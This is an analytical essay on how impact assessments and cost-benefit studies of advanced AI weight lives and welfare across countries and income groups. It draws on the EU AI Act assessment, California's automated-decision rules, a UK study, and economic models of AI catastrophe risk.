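# Weighing lives and welfare across countries in impact assessments of advanced AI

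## What a welfare weight is and how an assessment comes to contain one

An impact assessment sets out what a product, policy or law does, or would do, to the people it affects. Advanced AI affects people in many countries, and their incomes differ enormously. Assessors who want a single total must compare one person's gain with another's loss. A welfare weight is the number by which they multiply each person's gain or loss before adding it to everyone else's. Any total contains such weights, even if the assessors never mention them.

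### Three kinds of assessment

A regulatory impact assessment accompanies a proposed rule. The OECD, an organisation of mostly high-income countries that advises governments on economic policy, describes it as a systematic way to examine the positive and negative effects of regulations and their alternatives. Officials define a problem, state an objective, list the options, set out the costs and benefits of each and explain their choice. How much they quantify varies. In the United States, a 1993 executive order requires agencies to quantify costs and benefits, as far as feasible, for any rule likely to have an annual effect of $100 million or more on the economy (Hemel 2022, *Regulation and Redistribution with Lives in the Balance*). The OECD's best-practice principles do not always call for a full quantitative cost-benefit analysis.

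The impact assessment for the EU's AI Act puts a monetary value on costs but not on benefits, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) estimates the total cost of compliance at between €100 million and €500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, and verification could add another 2–5%. It describes the benefit for citizens without a figure, stating that the law "will mitigate risks to their safety and fundamental rights".

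Economists often write cost-benefit studies of AI risk without a particular rule in mind. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year of US output per head. The model has a single "representative agent", whose remaining life Jones values at about 180 years of average American consumption. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner 2025) gives the decision to a "benevolent social planner" and finds that the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an AI catastrophe, even at the lowest probabilities that AI experts assign to one. A model with one agent has no rich and poor people to weigh against each other, but Jones still made a choice about weights when he gave the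 agent an American's income and the value US policymakers place on a life.

A harm evaluation rates how much damage an AI system might do, or sets a cap on it. A developer may carry one out before releasing a model, and a legislature may write into law a number of deaths or an amount of damage above which it treats a risk as catastrophic. The result is usually a grade or a yes-or-no answer that leaves out benefits, but someone still has to add up deaths or losses to reach it. An evaluator who counts deaths gives each one a weight of one, except for deaths in places the count leaves out, which get a weight of zero.

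### How a risk of death gets a price

Cost-benefit analysts measure a benefit by willingness to pay, the most money a person would give up to have it. Ferranna, Hammitt and Robinson (2025), in *From Benefit–Cost Analysis to Social Welfare*, credit this measure with letting people judge what is good for them and putting very different effects into one unit. They say its main limitation is that people can only pay out of what they have, so the same benefit tends to be valued more highly when a wealthier person receives it.

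For deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life, or VSL. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a Q&A from the US Environmental Protection Agency, gives the standard illustration. Suppose each of 100,000 people could cut their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. On average, one fewer person in the group would die. If each person would pay $100 for the cut, the group would pay $10 million in total, which is the VSL. Dividing $100 by 1 in 100,000 gives the same number.

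The $10 million is the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death, not an estimate of what anyone would pay to escape certain death. The EPA has proposed calling it the "value of mortality risk reduction" because "value of a statistical life" sounds like a price on individual lives. Most of the evidence comes from labour markets. Of the 26 studies behind the EPA's standing guidance, 21 compared wages in safer and riskier jobs, and five used stated preferences. The guidance recommends $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, updated to the year of the analysis. The figure in the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) has risen with prices and incomes from $9.1 million for 2012 to $14.2 million for 2025.

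Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, distinguish a person's VSL from the value that an assessor puts on that person's death. VSL is an empirical estimate of what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of death, and it generally rises with income. US agencies take an average of these estimates and apply it to every American, rich or poor. Bressler and Heal imagine a factory whose pollution kills people in a poor community downwind, where the average VSL is $5 million. An agency using the national figure, then roughly $11 million, values each of those deaths at 2.2 times what the residents' own willingness to pay implies. In a rich community with an average VSL of $30 million, the agency would value each death at a little over a third of what those residents' willingness to pay implies. The agency is using these ratios as weights, although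 it does not present them that way.

### From money to welfare

An extra dollar helps a person less the more money they already have. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Utility measures how well off someone is, and marginal utility is what one more dollar adds to it. Hemel compares Jeff Bezos, the founder of Amazon, with a single parent at the poverty line. Traditional cost-benefit analysts count a dollar the same for both, though virtually everyone agrees that the parent needs it more.

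Economists bring this into an assessment with a social welfare function, a rule that turns the wellbeing of every person into one number for society. The utilitarian rule adds up everyone's wellbeing. Under a prioritarian rule, an improvement in wellbeing for someone badly off adds more to the number than an equal improvement for someone well off. This extra weight is applied on top of any difference in how much a dollar improves each person's wellbeing.

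Applying either rule in full takes a lot of data, but there is a shortcut. Ferranna and colleagues draw on a long line of work showing that a policy's effect on social welfare is roughly a weighted sum of what each person would pay for it or want as compensation for it. Each person's weight is the utility that person gets from one more dollar, multiplied by the rise in social welfare per unit of that person's utility. Both numbers describe the effects of small changes, so I expect the shortcut to work better for a small fee or a slight risk than for a loss that ruins someone.

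Written out, the total in any assessment has this form:

total = w₁ × e₁ + w₂ × e₂ + … + wₙ × eₙ

Here e is the effect on one person, in dollars, deaths or some other unit, and w is that person's weight. For a safety rule, the effect on one person is the reduction in their risk of death times the value of a statistical life (VSL), minus the cost. Hemel gives the example of a car-safety standard that adds $9 to the price of each vehicle and saves one life per million vehicles. At a VSL of $10 million, the benefit is $10 per vehicle, so each buyer gains $1. A buyer whose own VSL is $5 million gets a benefit of $5, and so loses $4. Conventional analysis sets every w to one and adds up the dollar effects.

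### How the weights get in

A person has standing in an assessment if it counts their gains and losses. Leaving someone out is the simplest way to assign them a weight, because a person without standing has a weight of zero, however large the effect on them.

Leaving an effect without a price can do the same thing less visibly. In early 2026 the EPA stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone. According to the regulatory analysis quoted in *Ignoring Lifesaving When Regulating Air Pollution*, from Harvard's Salata Institute, the agency would keep quantifying the emissions until it was confident enough in its modelling to price the effects properly. A spokesperson told ABC News (2026) that declining to monetize an effect is different from declining to value it. Officials may consider an unpriced effect when they make a decision, but it adds nothing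 to the sum. That zero applies to a kind of effect rather than to a person, but it becomes a welfare weight when the priced effects fall on one group and the unpriced ones on another. This happens in the summary for the AI Act, which prices what companies and public authorities pay but not what citizens gain.

Weights also enter an assessment that gives everyone standing and puts a price on every effect. Suppose two people each lose $100 because of the same AI system, and one has an income of $60,000 a year while the other has $3,000. The losses are equal in dollars and total $200. As a share of income, the first person loses about 0.17% and the second about 3.3%, which is twenty times as much.

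| How the assessor adds | Weight on the richer person's dollar | Weight on the poorer person's dollar | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the richer person has standing | 1 | 0 | $100 |
| Dollars as they stand | 1 | 1 | $200 |
| By share of income, in the richer person's dollars | 1 | 20 | $2,100 |

When both people lose, the weights change only the size of the total, but when one gains and the other loses, they can also turn a net gain into a net loss. Suppose the system brings the richer person $150 and costs the poorer one $100. Adding dollars gives a net gain of $50. Weighting by share of income counts the poorer person's loss as $2,000, which gives a net loss of $1,850. If the poorer person lives abroad and has no standing, the assessment counts only the $150 gain.

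Counting by share of income assumes that marginal utility halves when income doubles, which corresponds to an elasticity of marginal utility (η) of 1. Ferranna and colleagues report that estimates of η for high-income countries often fall between 1 and 2, so a factor of twenty is at the low end for these two people.

Adding up dollars without adjusting them also weights people's welfare. If losing $100 reduces the poorer person's welfare by twenty times as much as the richer person's, an assessor who treats the two losses as equal counts each unit of the richer person's welfare twenty times as heavily. Bressler and Heal prove the general version of this result, and economists call the implied factors Negishi weights. The EPA acknowledges that its cost-benefit test does not consider how benefits and costs are distributed among people, and says the test will typically need to be supplemented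 with other information.

### The order of decisions

The first choice in an assessment is who has standing, meaning whose benefits and costs count. Anyone without standing has a weight of zero, so the later choices don't affect how they are counted. People abroad often have no standing. Bressler and Heal note that the vast majority of US regulatory impact assessments quantify only domestic benefits and costs.

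The assessor needs to set a monetary value on the death of each person who remains in the assessment. This value can be the same for everyone, or it can depend on what each group would pay to reduce its risk of death, in which case it varies with income.

The assessor has to weight money after pricing the deaths, because the right weights depend on how the deaths were priced. Ferranna and colleagues designed their weights for analyses in which VSL already differs between people, and they tell analysts who have used a single average VSL to undo that first. Otherwise the value of a poorer person's death is raised twice, first by the average, which puts it above that person's willingness to pay, and then by the weight. Hemel warns that weighting poorer people's dollars more heavily while keeping one VSL for everybody could even move resources from poor to rich, since it can favour safety rules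 that cost poorer buyers more than the protection is worth to them.

The assessor must also decide what to show the reader. Bressler and Heal want the number of deaths reported before any money value, with the assumptions behind the conversion stated openly. Ferranna and colleagues want analysts to present results under several sets of weights and leave the ethical choice to policymakers. They also point out that the weights do not depend on the policy under assessment. An assessor can therefore calculate them in advance, and could publish them before knowing how they will affect the result.

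## What regulatory assessments of AI count and leave out

A reader can work out the welfare weights in a published assessment even when the assessors never state them. Most of the evidence is in the summary tables and in the annexes on method. The work takes four steps:

1. List the groups that the assessors name as affected, and add any group the policy would plausibly reach that is missing from their list.
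2. For each group, note which effects have a money value and which appear only in words or in some other unit, such as staff numbers.
3. For each money value, find the unit price behind it, such as an hourly wage or a loss per crime, and find out whose wages or losses the assessors used.
4. Copy out everything they mark as unquantified, with the reason they give.

Groups that an assessment leaves out, and effects it gives no monetary value, add nothing to the total. Officials may still have considered them, so it is worth checking how important the decision implies these groups and effects are.

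### The EU's AI Act

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), whose executive summary was described earlier, covers five options for regulating AI, from a voluntary label to obligations for every AI system. The Commission preferred binding rules for high-risk systems, with voluntary codes of conduct for the rest.

An annex names four affected groups: businesses, the public bodies that would supervise them or set standards, "individuals/citizens" and researchers. The table below condenses the Commission's tables for the preferred option and adds a row for people outside the EU.

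| Group | Costs | Benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses | €6,000–7,000 per application for compliance; €3,000–7,500 for verification by an outside body, where required; €5,000–8,000 a year for human oversight | Trust, legal certainty and higher uptake: "Not directly quantifiable" |
| Public authorities | 1–25 full-time staff per member state and 5 at EU level | None listed |
| Citizens | None listed | Fewer risks to safety and rights, more beneficial applications: "Not quantifiable" |
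| People outside the EU | No row | No row |

Consultants calculated the compliance costs by estimating how long each task would take and multiplying the time by €32, the average hourly wage in the EU's information and communication sector. This came to €2,763 per application for the requirements on data, €4,390 for documentation and €3,627 for providing information. The Commission rounded the sum to €10,000 and cut it by about a third, because companies would do some of this work anyway.

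Some of those consulted said that €32 an hour was too low. The Commission replied that these respondents operated in more advanced economies, and that an EU average was reasonable given the differences between countries. The assessment therefore overstates the cost of an hour of work in poorer member states and understates it in richer ones. US agencies also use an average when they apply one value of a statistical life to every American.

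The Commission labels a missing benefit "not directly quantifiable" if it could in theory be calculated with much more data or many assumptions. It reserves "not quantifiable" for benefits that are impossible to calculate, such as the economic value of avoiding infringements of fundamental rights. Both benefits to businesses carry the first label, and both benefits to citizens carry the second. The second label seems too strong for safety, which includes deaths and injuries, because US agencies routinely put a monetary value on the risk of death. The Commission probably lacked a forecast of how many accidents the law would prevent, and under its own definitions that shortage of data would make the safety benefit "not directly quantifiable".

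The Commission cited one large benefit figure in a footnote, but not in the table of benefits. The European Parliamentary Research Service had estimated that a common EU framework on AI ethics, compared with separate national ones, could add €294.9 billion to the EU's GDP and 4.6 million jobs by 2030.

The public consultation was open to people outside the EU and drew contributions from India, Brazil and Syria, among other countries, but taking part did not give them standing in the assessment. The Commission describes its preferred option as limiting risks to the "fundamental rights and safety of EU citizens". The rules would apply to suppliers wherever they are based, so the businesses in the first row include foreign companies that sell in the EU. The tables have a place for those companies' costs but none for harm to foreign individuals.

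In its discussion of competitiveness, the Commission expects that companies would not move high-risk AI development abroad, because every supplier would face the same requirements in the EU, and European companies that sell only to other countries would not have to meet them. It also describes recruitment software that is profitable only if the provider does not have to stop it from discriminating against women. Inside the EU, the right to non-discrimination would prevail over the lost business. But a European company could still sell the software elsewhere, and no row in the tables covers the harm to women rejected there.

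The Commission did not estimate benefits in euros, so it compared its options by giving each one up to three plus signs on several criteria. The broadest option, covering every AI system, would have cost about €3 billion in compliance and €1 billion to €3 billion in verification. Binding rules for high-risk systems alone would have cost €100 million to €500 million in compliance and about €100 million in verification. By rejecting the broadest option, the Commission implied that the extra protection was worth less than the difference of roughly €3.4 billion to €5.8 billion. It expected "no or only small additional benefits" from that option, although it had also rated it the most effective at keeping AI safe and protecting rights. Without an estimate of the benefits, nobody can check which of these judgements was right.

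The Regulatory Scrutiny Board (2021), which reviews the Commission's impact assessments, gave the first draft a negative opinion and the second a positive one. Its complaints about figures all concerned costs. In the first opinion, it asked how large the costs were for the systems the law would regulate and whether those costs might keep small companies out of the market. In the second, it asked for the sources and methods behind the cost estimates. It attached the table of unquantified benefits to its positive opinion, but it did not ask the Commission to estimate any of those benefits in either opinion. Officials who expect this kind of review have good reason to spend their time on the cost estimates.

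### California's rules on automated decisions

In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency was preparing rules on cybersecurity audits, privacy risk assessments and automated decision-making technology. Among other things, the rules would let people opt out of certain automated decisions and find out how a company had used the technology on them. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the rules would directly cost businesses $3.5 billion in the first year. They entered this cost into a model of the state's economy and projected that California's output in 2027 would be $27 billion below the baseline, mostly because companies would invest less. They projected that the effect would become positive later in the decade, as the benefits they had priced overtook the costs.

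Those priced benefits come entirely from seven kinds of cybercrime, including ransomware, identity theft and corporate data breaches. Behnke and colleagues started with the losses in California that victims reported to the FBI between 2016 and 2023. They projected these forward to $2.4 billion in 2027 and $105.2 billion in 2036, then multiplied by five, because the FBI had found that only about 20% of one ransomware group's victims reported the crime. Finally, they assumed that the rules would prevent 12.6% of the losses:

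$2.4 billion × 5 × 0.126 = $1.5 billion in 2027

The same calculation gives $66.3 billion in 2036. The 12.6% comes from an IBM survey of organisations around the world, in which data breaches cost those with poor regulatory compliance that much more than the average. Other differences between the organisations may explain part of this gap.

The projection for 2036 is the weakest part, and I would put very little trust in it. It implies a rise from $2.4 billion to $105.2 billion in nine years, or about 52% a year. Behnke and colleagues calculated the growth rate for each crime by dividing its total growth by the number of years, and their projections make sense only if they then compounded that rate. This exaggerates growth. A loss that quadrupled over seven years would get a rate of 43% a year, which would increase it twelvefold over the next seven.

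Behnke and colleagues found no data to price any benefit of the rules on automated decisions, the part of the package closest to AI. They describe the benefits in words: less discrimination in hiring, less use of personal profiles to set prices, and better health for people who avoid discrimination. The total does include the cost to companies of following these rules. Behnke and colleagues also considered a weaker package, with direct costs about 31% lower, and a stronger one, with costs 83% higher. They state that the unquantified benefits apply to these alternatives too, but readers cannot use those benefits to choose between the packages without some idea of how much larger or smaller they would be.

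The assessment counts effects only on Californians. Behnke and colleagues put the number of affected consumers at 39,128,162, the state's whole population, and model only the California economy. If the rules lead a customer to switch from one California company to another in the same industry, the gain and the loss cancel out. If the customer switches to a company in Nevada, the model includes California's loss but omits Nevada's gain. A company that improves its security to comply will often also protect its customers in Oregon or India, but they are not included in the count of affected consumers.

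The agency later narrowed the rules. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), this cut the agency's estimate of compliance costs over ten years from $9.725 billion to $4.835 billion. The state's chamber of commerce had objected that the draft's figures drastically underestimated the costs (CalChamber, 2025). The narrowed rules won state approval in September 2025 and began to take effect in January 2026, as Skadden's *California Finalizes CPPA Regulations* (2025) reports. The agency's accounts show the narrowing as a saving of almost $4.9 billion, but they put no price on any protection against discriminatory decisions that people may have lost.

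### The UK's evidence study

Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), a study for the UK government, compares no further AI regulation with two hypothetical reforms, a central AI regulator and changes to existing sectoral rules. The consultants modelled the effects on the value of the UK's AI market, the government's own costs, and the costs to other firms that build AI for their own use. They discussed harm to consumers only qualitatively because they did not think the benefits of preventing it could be quantified yet.

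Frontier Economics found that banning some AI systems would reduce the value of the market far more than the other regulatory measures would, but it also called prohibition the main regulatory tool for preventing harm. Anyone who ranked the measures by the modelled figures would therefore put the most protective one last. The firm warned readers against drawing conclusions from the numbers alone.

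They did model one benefit to consumers, trust. People who trust AI more may buy more of it and share more data, and Frontier Economics found that this could offset a significant part of the cost of regulation, though the evidence was thin. Trust was quantified because it affects sales. The California estimates similarly count avoided cybercrime as savings to businesses. When a biased system rejects a job applicant, the applicant also loses money, but that loss does not appear in any company's accounts.

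In its conclusions, the consultancy Frontier Economics discussed other countries in terms of trade. It expected differences between UK and foreign rules to raise costs for firms that sell AI across borders, and recommended more research on the size of this effect.

### What a missing price does to the result

Suppose a rule has priced benefits B, priced costs C and unpriced benefits U. The published result is B − C, while the full result is B + U − C. If B is larger than C, leaving out U does not change whether the rule passes, though it can change which version of the rule looks best. If most of the benefits are in U, the rule looks like a net loss however good it is, and stricter versions look worse than weaker ones because the published result includes their extra costs but not their extra benefits.

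Officials can reply that a false number is worse than none. Readers can tell that a blank leaves something out, but they may take $66.3 billion for a forecast and repeat it without the assumptions. The EPA made a similar argument when it stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of cleaner air. California shows that the worry is realistic. IAPP's *CPPA Board Finalizes Long Awaited ADMT, Risk Assessment Rules* compares the lower compliance cost of the final rules with much higher estimated economic benefits. That comparison presumably depends on the projection of avoided cybercrimes, the only benefits to which the 2024 assessment gave a dollar value.

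Some people object to pricing certain effects, however good the data are. If discrimination has a price, a company that gains enough from it would seem justified in discriminating. The European Commission roughly shared this objection when it wrote that non-discrimination would prevail over the loss of economic activity. It treated the right as a limit on what companies may do, which is reasonable. But a reader who only adds up the tables will give that right a weight of zero, although the Commission meant it to outweigh the money. An assessor who treats a right as a limit should say so next to the total.

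The European Commission left the AI Act's benefits to businesses out of its table because estimating them would need "large numbers of assumptions", but its cost estimates also relied on a good deal of guesswork. It assumed that an average AI system costs €170,000 to develop, based on the websites of three commercial firms. Forecasts of AI investment in the EU in 2025 ranged from €30 billion to €65 billion. The Commission guessed that 5% to 15% of applications would be high-risk, before legislators had settled the list. It still published a total cost, as a range. The need for assumptions is a weaker reason to omit benefits when officials don't apply the same standard to costs, and this uneven treatment biases the result against regulation, even if each omission is honest.

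A break-even calculation lets an assessor avoid both leaving the unpriced benefits blank and giving them a false value. The assessor works out how large those benefits would have to be for the rule to be worthwhile, which is the costs minus the priced benefits (C − B), and readers judge whether that is plausible. If a system costs €7,000 to bring into line with the AI Act and makes decisions about 10,000 people, the rule breaks even if the protection is worth 70 cents to each of them. The preferred option as a whole has compliance costs of €100 million to €500 million, so it would break even if it prevented 10 to 50 deaths at a round value of €10 million per death, or 100 to 500 deaths at €1 million. The assessor still has to choose a value for a death or show the result under several.

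Better data can also supply some of the missing estimates later. The Commission planned to have national authorities collect reports of serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, and to express them as totals and as a share of the citizens concerned. Those counts could help the Commission estimate the safety benefits when it reviews the law. They would not cover people outside the EU harmed by European systems unless someone also collected reports there.

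## How cost-benefit studies of AI risk and AI regulation value lives

The officials who assessed AI rules in Brussels and California did not assign a monetary value to deaths. Economists who study AI catastrophes focus almost entirely on deaths when they put a monetary value on harm, so their results depend heavily on the value they assign to each life and how many lives they count.

### Jones's calculation

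Stanford economist Charles Jones starts with the calculation described earlier, in which avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, Jones estimates that spending 5% of GDP a year to avoid it could make sense.

The sum ignores whether the money would work. To include that, Jones builds a model in which one person splits their income between consumption and safety. The risk of extinction depends on x, the person's spending on safety:

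risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. Spending can remove only a share φ of it, and α sets how fast the risk falls as spending rises. Each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before. The person keeps paying until another dollar would do them more good as consumption, and at that point:

safety spending ÷ consumption = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

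Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of remaining life is a multiple of one year's consumption. Using numbers he considers low, Jones gets 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

His baseline is less cautious. The risk is 1%, it arrives after ten years, and money can remove half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.75%. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which still leaves a risk of 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

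| Assumption | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove 20% of the risk instead of 50% | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk instead of 50% | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| The danger arrives after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2 |
| Future people count too, as many as are alive now | 29.5 |

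Jones also ran the model 10 million times, drawing the inputs at random from wide ranges and placing no value on future generations. Spending at least 1% of GDP a year was best in 65% of the runs. In 33%, the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it. The weak point is that Jones had no data on how much each dollar spent reduces risk, so he assumed that spending a year's GDP could remove anywhere from none to 99% of the removable risk. In slides from August 2025, Jones called a much smaller figure, a third of 1% of GDP or about $100 billion, "straightforward to justify".

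Jones's model values a life at 180 times yearly consumption, based on an American aged about 40. The multiple is roughly $10 million divided by $56,000, the average American's yearly consumption. An AI catastrophe of this kind would kill people in every country, but the calibration includes no value for lives outside the United States. Jones doesn't quite give foreigners a weight of zero, because he sets the population to one and reports his result as a share of GDP, which readers could apply to India or to the whole world. Applying it to India assumes that an Indian's life is also worth 180 times an Indian's yearly consumption.

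### Counting everyone

The total changes a great deal with the number of people in the sum and the value of each life. OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* puts the global average at $2.7 million and the US value at $8.5 million, on the assumption that VSL rises in proportion to income. For a 1% risk of death:

| Lives counted | Value of each life | Value of avoiding the risk | Americans' share |
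|---|---|---|---|
| 340 million Americans | $10 million | $34 trillion | 100% |
| 8.2 billion people | $10 million | $820 trillion | 4% |
| 8.2 billion people | $2.7 million | $221 trillion | 4% |
| 8.2 billion people | Rises with income, average $2.7 million | $221 trillion | 13% |

The last two rows have the same $221 trillion total but weight deaths differently, so a study that reports only the total doesn't show which weights it used. If every life is valued at $2.7 million, all deaths count equally. If values follow income, Americans, who are 4% of the people, account for 13% of the total, and an American's death counts about 3.5 times as much as the average death elsewhere.

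The $820 trillion expresses the assessor's judgement about equality rather than willingness to pay in the ordinary sense. An assessor may have good reasons to value every life at $10 million, but most people in the world could not pay the resulting $100,000 each, which is 33 years' income for someone living on $3,000 a year. The Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026), a lecture by the government minister Andrew Leigh, combines Jones's approach with the global population and concludes that the willingness to pay "becomes very large". The total is very large at either value, but almost four times as large at $10 million per life as at $2.7 million.

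Jones's results apply to other countries better as percentages of GDP than as dollar amounts. If VSL is proportional to income, a life is worth the same number of years' consumption everywhere, and the model gives the same share of GDP for a poor world as for a rich one. The OECD also suggests testing a steeper relationship for low- and middle-income countries, in which VSL falls by 1.5% for each 1% fall in income. Under that relationship, a life would be worth a third as many years' consumption in a world where everyone had a ninth of an American's income. The best level of spending in Jones's formula would then fall from 15.8% of GDP to about 4%.

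### Would countries pay that much?

Judith Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees with Jones that society should spend significantly more on AI safety, but doubts that his figures show what countries are willing to spend. Adding up the values of individual lives assumes that everyone dying is as bad as the sum of the separate deaths, and the public may not see extinction that way. People could think it is worse, since extinction also ends everything they hoped would outlast them. Chevalier raises the possibility that they think it is less bad.

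She also points out that the usual evidence on VSL comes from spending that mostly protects the people who pay. Jones compares AI with Covid-19, to which the United States responded by giving up about 4% of GDP when the mortality risk was roughly 0.3%. People who stayed at home reduced their own risk most, and a government that paid for vaccines could give them to its own citizens first. But a country that prevents an AI catastrophe protects everyone, including countries that paid nothing.

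Jones's model can show how much it matters whether a country counts foreigners. If GDP in the model is taken to be the world's, and a country producing a quarter of it acts alone, each percent of its own GDP that it spends buys a quarter as much safety as a percent of world GDP would. If the country also counts only its own citizens, and the other baseline values are unchanged, its best spending falls from 15.8% of GDP to about 1.5%. For a country producing less than about 24% of world output, the best amount is zero. This result comes mostly from leaving foreigners out of the calculation.

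### The asteroid calculation

To see what a government actually pays to prevent extinction, Chevalier looks at asteroids. In 2015 the United States began serious work on deflecting them, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the path of a harmless one. She works out the value of an American life from the cost:

1. The chance that an asteroid might end civilisation is about 1 in 700,000 a year.
2. The chance of a smaller "city-killer" is about 1 in 20,000 a year. The United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so the chance that one hits it is about 1 in a million.
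3. Together these make about 2.4 in a million a year. Chevalier guesses that the programme halved this, which comes to 12 in a million over ten years.
4. Multiplied by 340 million Americans, that is about 4,080 lives.
5. The programme cost $3 billion, on a generous estimate, so each life cost about $0.75 million.

Jones's benchmark for a life ten years from now is $7.5 million, ten times as much.

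The arithmetic is right, but the fourth step assumes a city-killer would kill the entire US population. If it would instead kill a million people, city-killers add only about five of the expected deaths, the programme saves about 2,430 lives, and the value per life rises to $1.2 million. The table starts from these corrected figures and changes one other thing at a time.

| Calculation | Implied value of a life |
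|---|---|
| Chevalier's inputs | $0.75 million |
| A city-killer kills a million people | $1.2 million |
| The programme cost $2 billion | $0.8 million |
| The protection lasts 50 years and needs no upkeep | $0.25 million |
| Everyone in the world counts | $0.05 million |

The $3 billion in the last row is consistent with a Congress that values each American life at $1.2 million and foreign lives at nothing, but also with one that values every life on Earth at $50,000. We therefore can't use spending on a global danger to infer how a government weighs domestic and foreign lives without separately assuming whose lives it considered.

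There is also reason to think all these values are too low. A household that buys a $20 smoke alarm values the protection at $20 or more, and it might have paid far more. Chevalier deals with this by assuming constant returns, meaning that another $3 billion would have saved as many lives as the first. If it would have saved only a tenth as many, a Congress that valued American lives at nearly $12 million would still have stopped where it did. She acknowledges that worse returns would raise the figure, but the size of the increase is unknown, and $0.75 million is too uncertain to use as the value of a life in an AI assessment.

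Chevalier's international comparison does not depend on that figure. By her estimate, the EU spends about half as much per person as the United States on guarding against asteroids, and other countries spend almost nothing. She thought Europe's lower spending was in line with its lower VSL, which earlier studies put at about half the American one. The OECD's newer estimates are nearly equal, at $8.4 million and $8.5 million, so by that standard Europe's spending falls further short. Chevalier expects free-riding to be worse with AI because AI also brings immediate income. Countries with more urgent uses for that income may take risks that the rest of the world would rather avoid.

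### Studies from 2026 that go beyond one decision-maker

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, that choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. Each state's best response is to pause if it perceives the cost of a catastrophe to be above its own threshold. When the two are almost level, both may race even though they expect the race to end in ruin, because each fears the other's lead even more. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model competing firms and find that in a large enough market, firms race even when they expect winning to leave them worse off. These models help to predict behaviour, but an assessor who wants a total across countries would still have to decide how one state's losses compare with the other's. The April 2026 revision of *The Economics of p(doom)* avoids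 that comparison by keeping a single planner who acts for all humankind.

Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) counts years of life across the world's population instead of using money. It assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and that a successful superintelligence would provide medicine that raises this to 1,400. Launching it then increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below about 97%. A year of life has the same weight in Chad as in Switzerland, so the value of a death does not depend on income.

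The average still doesn't show how the gains are distributed. Suppose only a tenth of the world gets the new medicine. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so Bostrom's rule would allow a risk of up to 77%. The other nine-tenths would face that risk and gain no years. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worse off favours an earlier launch, because people who are poor or sick have less to lose and more to gain. That argument holds only if the benefits reach them. He acknowledges that citizens of the leading country might benefit more than others.

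### Deaths from the cost of regulation

Opponents of AI rules also use the value of a statistical life. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, responded to a draft White House memo on federal agencies' use of AI with *Important question*, which is about how many deaths new AI regulations will cause. It argues that regulations reduce people's incomes, so they spend less on staying safe and healthy. The institute estimates one death for every $75 million of lost income.

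The Regulatory Review's *How Much of an Income Drop Will Take a Life?* (2018) explains where such a number comes from. Suppose a $100 visit to the doctor reduces a person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and people put ten cents of every extra dollar towards these visits. A $1,000 tax then costs each person one visit. Tax 100,000 people this much and one of them dies, at a total cost of $100 million. In general:

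loss that causes one death = VSL ÷ share of an extra dollar that people spend on health

Broughel and Viscusi (2017), in *Death by Regulation*, used a VSL of $9.4 million and a health share of 7.6% to 12.5%, which gave a range of $75 million to $123 million per death. An update, *The Mortality Cost of Expenditures*, raised the range to $83–134 million for 2019. The institute's figure of $75 million is at the low end, which gives the highest estimate of deaths.

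The formula makes it unnecessary to measure the effect of income on death directly, which is hard because illness also makes people poorer. Studies that tried to measure it in the United States estimated one death for every $8 million to $26 million of lost income, and Broughel and Viscusi consider those figures too low because illness also reduces income. The evidence they review from sudden changes in income is mixed. Mortality fell by 2% in US counties four or more years after a Native American casino opened, but a study of Swedish lottery winners found no effect on adult deaths.

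The conclusion of the Competitive Enterprise Institute's worked example doesn't follow from its inputs. In the example, a rule costs $1 billion today and saves 50 lives in five years. The institute assumes that every $75 million lost causes one death, so the cost causes 13 deaths at first. But $750 million of it would have been invested at 7% a year, so the loss keeps growing, while the loss needed to cause a death grows by 2% a year. The institute concludes that the deaths exceed the 50 lives saved after about ten years. Its inputs give 19 deaths after ten years and don't give 50 until year 33. The example also leaves out what the 50 survivors would earn and invest in the meantime.

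Adding these deaths to an ordinary cost-benefit total would count part of the cost twice. If a $1,000 tax makes someone skip a $100 visit to the doctor, the $1,000 already includes the $100 they would have spent on the visit. Broughel and Viscusi nevertheless suggest including the extra deaths when calculating net benefits. With their low-end figure, this adds about 12 cents to every dollar of cost.

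The test rarely changes the conclusion about a rule meant to save lives, because the costs of a rule that spends $75 million per life saved already exceed its benefits at a VSL of $10 million. It has more effect on rules with other aims. At the institute's rate, California's privacy and automated-decision rules, with estimated first-year costs of $3.5 billion, would cause 47 deaths and save no lives. A consistent assessment would also have to count the lives saved when people keep jobs and wages that a biased system would have denied them.

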